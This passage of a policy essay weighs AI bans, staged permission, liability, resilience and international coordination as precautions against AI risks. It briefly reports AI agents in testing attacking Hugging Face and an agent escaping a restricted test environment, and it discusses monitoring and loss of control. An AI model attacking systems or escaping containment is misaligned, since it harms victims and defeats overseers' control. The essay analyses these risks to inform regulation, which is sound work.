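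Whether measures short of a general ban on AI development would be enough depends on the harm. Developers can reduce the danger from biological weapons with filters, tests and stronger security, so a ban would be hard to defend on that ground alone. The same applies to cyberattacks, at least while the damage can be repaired. Nobody has shown that lesser measures would prevent a permanent loss of control over AI.

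Suppose an uncontrollable model would do harm worth 1,000, in any unit, and a ban would prevent all of it at a cost of 100. External testing would cost 10 and prevent 80 per cent of the harm. The ban is better than doing nothing if the chance of the harm is above 10 per cent. But the chance must be above 45 per cent for the ban to be better than testing, because testing would already prevent most of the harm. If testing would prevent only 20 per cent of the harm, that threshold falls to about 11 per cent.

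Two people who agree about the chance of catastrophe can disagree about a ban if only one of them trusts the tests. METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rising risk from misalignment. Their doubt is a reason to improve the tests, and it strengthens the case for banning models that nobody yet knows how to test.

Another problem with the Sanders–Casar ban is that it is permanent. The European Commission requires officials to review precautionary measures as the science develops, and France's Charter allows only temporary ones. Congress could repeal the ban, but the bill's summary includes no procedure for lifting it if researchers learn to control superintelligence. The October 2025 statement is better because it specifies what would end its proposed prohibition. The bill's pause on other advanced models is temporary, although a slow or underfunded agency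 could prolong it for years.

A regularly reviewed ban on superintelligence alone could be proportionate if the evidence of an irreversible loss of control were good enough and milder measures looked unreliable. A general ban on developing AI would be much harder to justify, since it would give up many benefits to prevent harms that safeguards can reduce.

### Permission in stages

Amodei's plan is a form of adaptive management, and developers have already shown how demanding parts of it are. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest phase of training, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20 per cent extra computing power,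 according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. These measures are a heavy burden on the companies, but a far lighter one than stopping would be.

Amodei says the delay also helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. This work makes it harder to steal a model, but it doesn't show whether people could control a much more capable one, which is the most important uncertainty.

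Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait that long before using the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety researchers may use it during the wait. Two weeks can be enough to learn something about a particular model. In six days at OpenAI's offices, METR's team established much of what the public knows about the July attack. But outsiders would need to be inside the company when the wait began, and developers would have to act on the outsiders' findings.

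Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because a company can continue its research with its previous model, which is only slightly less capable.

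These figures depend on one model of a process that nobody has observed, but the reasoning is sound. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, believes researchers need several years to learn how to control superintelligence. If so, a delay of four months will not provide the missing knowledge. A waiting period can still catch faults in each new model, but any longer delay has to come from the capability thresholds, which can stop a company for as long as its safeguards are inadequate.

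For this to work, the thresholds must satisfy the conditions that Preston and the New Zealand court set for adaptive management. Altman and Brockman's proposal doesn't yet, because it has no first limit, no inspector and no sanction. Downes (2026) dismisses it in *People must remain in control of the future* as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, since any such scheme has to start without agreed numbers, but it fairly describes what a regulator could enforce today. Perplexity is also an incomplete measure, because a model's skill at predicting text doesn't show whether people can stop it. OpenAI partly accepts this, as it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

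The stages must also start before a model's release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. Amodei would require an assessment when training or internal use begins. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes some way towards this by proposing that structured safety documentation be required before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Ideally, the documentation would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument of the kind that aviation and nuclear engineers use, but OpenAI concedes that nobody can yet make one as rigorous for AI.

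Testers know roughly what to look for when assessing the risks of biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a staged scheme is easier to justify than a ban for those risks. It could also cover loss of control, as long as a model that fails its tests really does stay untrained or unused.

### Paying for the damage afterwards

Liability could be a lesser measure than either, because it leaves developers free to decide how to prevent harm. The Future of Life Institute would make liability strict, because victims can't see inside a developer's laboratory to prove negligence. Amodei disagrees. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that regulation should supplement liability.

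The Institute has the better argument about evidence. Outsiders have had trouble getting even developers' risk assessments, and a family suing after an epidemic would have far more trouble getting the evidence it needed. But strict liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A developer worth $50 billion loses no more from a $5 trillion disaster than from a $50 billion one, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger one. After an extinction, there would be nobody to sue. The bill could be a useful addition to Amodei's plan, but it can't replace precautions against the gravest harms.

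### Benefits, definitions and incumbents

Opponents of precaution made their case before any of these proposals existed. Kaivanto quotes a 2019 report in which Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argued that "speculative concerns" should not hold back AI's "concrete benefits". They drew on Adam Thierer's idea of permissionless innovation, which holds that companies should generally be allowed to experiment unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and that society can deal with any problems later.

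This was a reasonable description of much of the debate in 2019, and *Pfizer* and *Telstra* would also exclude purely speculative concerns. But after the incidents of 2026, autonomous cyberattacks are no longer purely speculative, and acting later works only for harm that people can still repair. The benefits remain a good argument against broad restrictions, so proportionality requires an authority to take them into account.

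*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, objects more narrowly that risk-management rules based on precaution suit older, data-analysing AI better than large language models. It argues that regulators should instead write rules for specific applications. Such rules can work for a program with a single purpose, but they would not have helped Hugging Face, because nobody had built an application when the agents attacked.

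Definitions cause more trouble. The magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the Sanders–Casar bill would criminalise today's AI. This objection is serious because, under the wording in the sponsors' summary, a system need only match human performance across a broad range of tasks to be covered. A prosecutor might argue that current models already do, or that someone could easily modify them to. Because violators could face up to 20 years in prison, developers would need to know in advance which models the ban covered. The October 2025 statement avoids much of this problem by covering only AI that outperforms everyone at nearly everything. Congress could adopt a similar definition, but it would also need tests that identify such a system before a developer finishes building it.

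David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. A large company can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new rival can. Karpf (2026), who favours regulation, also objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to letting Amodei set the pace when his company is winning the race.

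Legislators can reduce this advantage by exempting small firms. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require licensed outside verifiers only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Amodei's plan also exempts companies far from the frontier. Neither exemption helps a challenger that has almost caught up. The FRONTIER Act would also let each developer choose its own verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. The objection is a good reason for public officials to write the thresholds and pick the testers, rather than to have no thresholds.

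### Resilience instead of restraint

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan object to the emphasis on restraint in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they think the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

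Resilience can be a precaution. Turner and Hartzell listed preparing to repair a harm as one possible meaning of "precautionary measures". A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can recover from an attack by any AI agent, whichever company or country built it. Better surveillance for new diseases would help against both natural and deliberate epidemics. These measures don't delay anyone's research, so a regulator who must choose the least burdensome option should consider them first.

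Resilience measures do less for harms that nobody can repair. Backups limit the damage from an attack that ends, but they are little use against a system that people can never regain control of. In an epidemic, a vaccine might arrive after many people had died. The argument for resilience is therefore strong for most cyberattacks, fairly strong for biological weapons, and weak for a permanent loss of control. Kapoor and his co-authors would probably reply that the last case is the least certain. That is true, but its irreversibility is also the reason to act on weaker evidence.

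### If other countries don't join

A national measure may fail because AI developers elsewhere continue the work it restricts. A burdensome measure that can't achieve its aim is hard to justify as proportionate. Parekh reports Amodei's view that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If a Chinese developer would build an uncontrollable system a year after an American one, an American ban alone would delay such a system by about a year.

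National precautions work better against accidents caused by a country's own developers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company, and better American rules could have stopped them regardless of what China did. National precautions also work for a developer's own security, tests and filters. They fail mainly against harms that a single developer in any country could inflict on the whole world.

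OpenAI reports a similar problem among companies. In September, after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". It wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Demis Hassabis, who heads its rival Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused. Amodei, who heads another rival, said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

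Lifland and Amodei disagree about whether the United States should pause first. Lifland wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei fears that a pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, so he prefers to keep restricting exports to China while the two governments work together on safety. The governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. They could use it to warn each other about accidents, but it would not oblige either of them to slow down.
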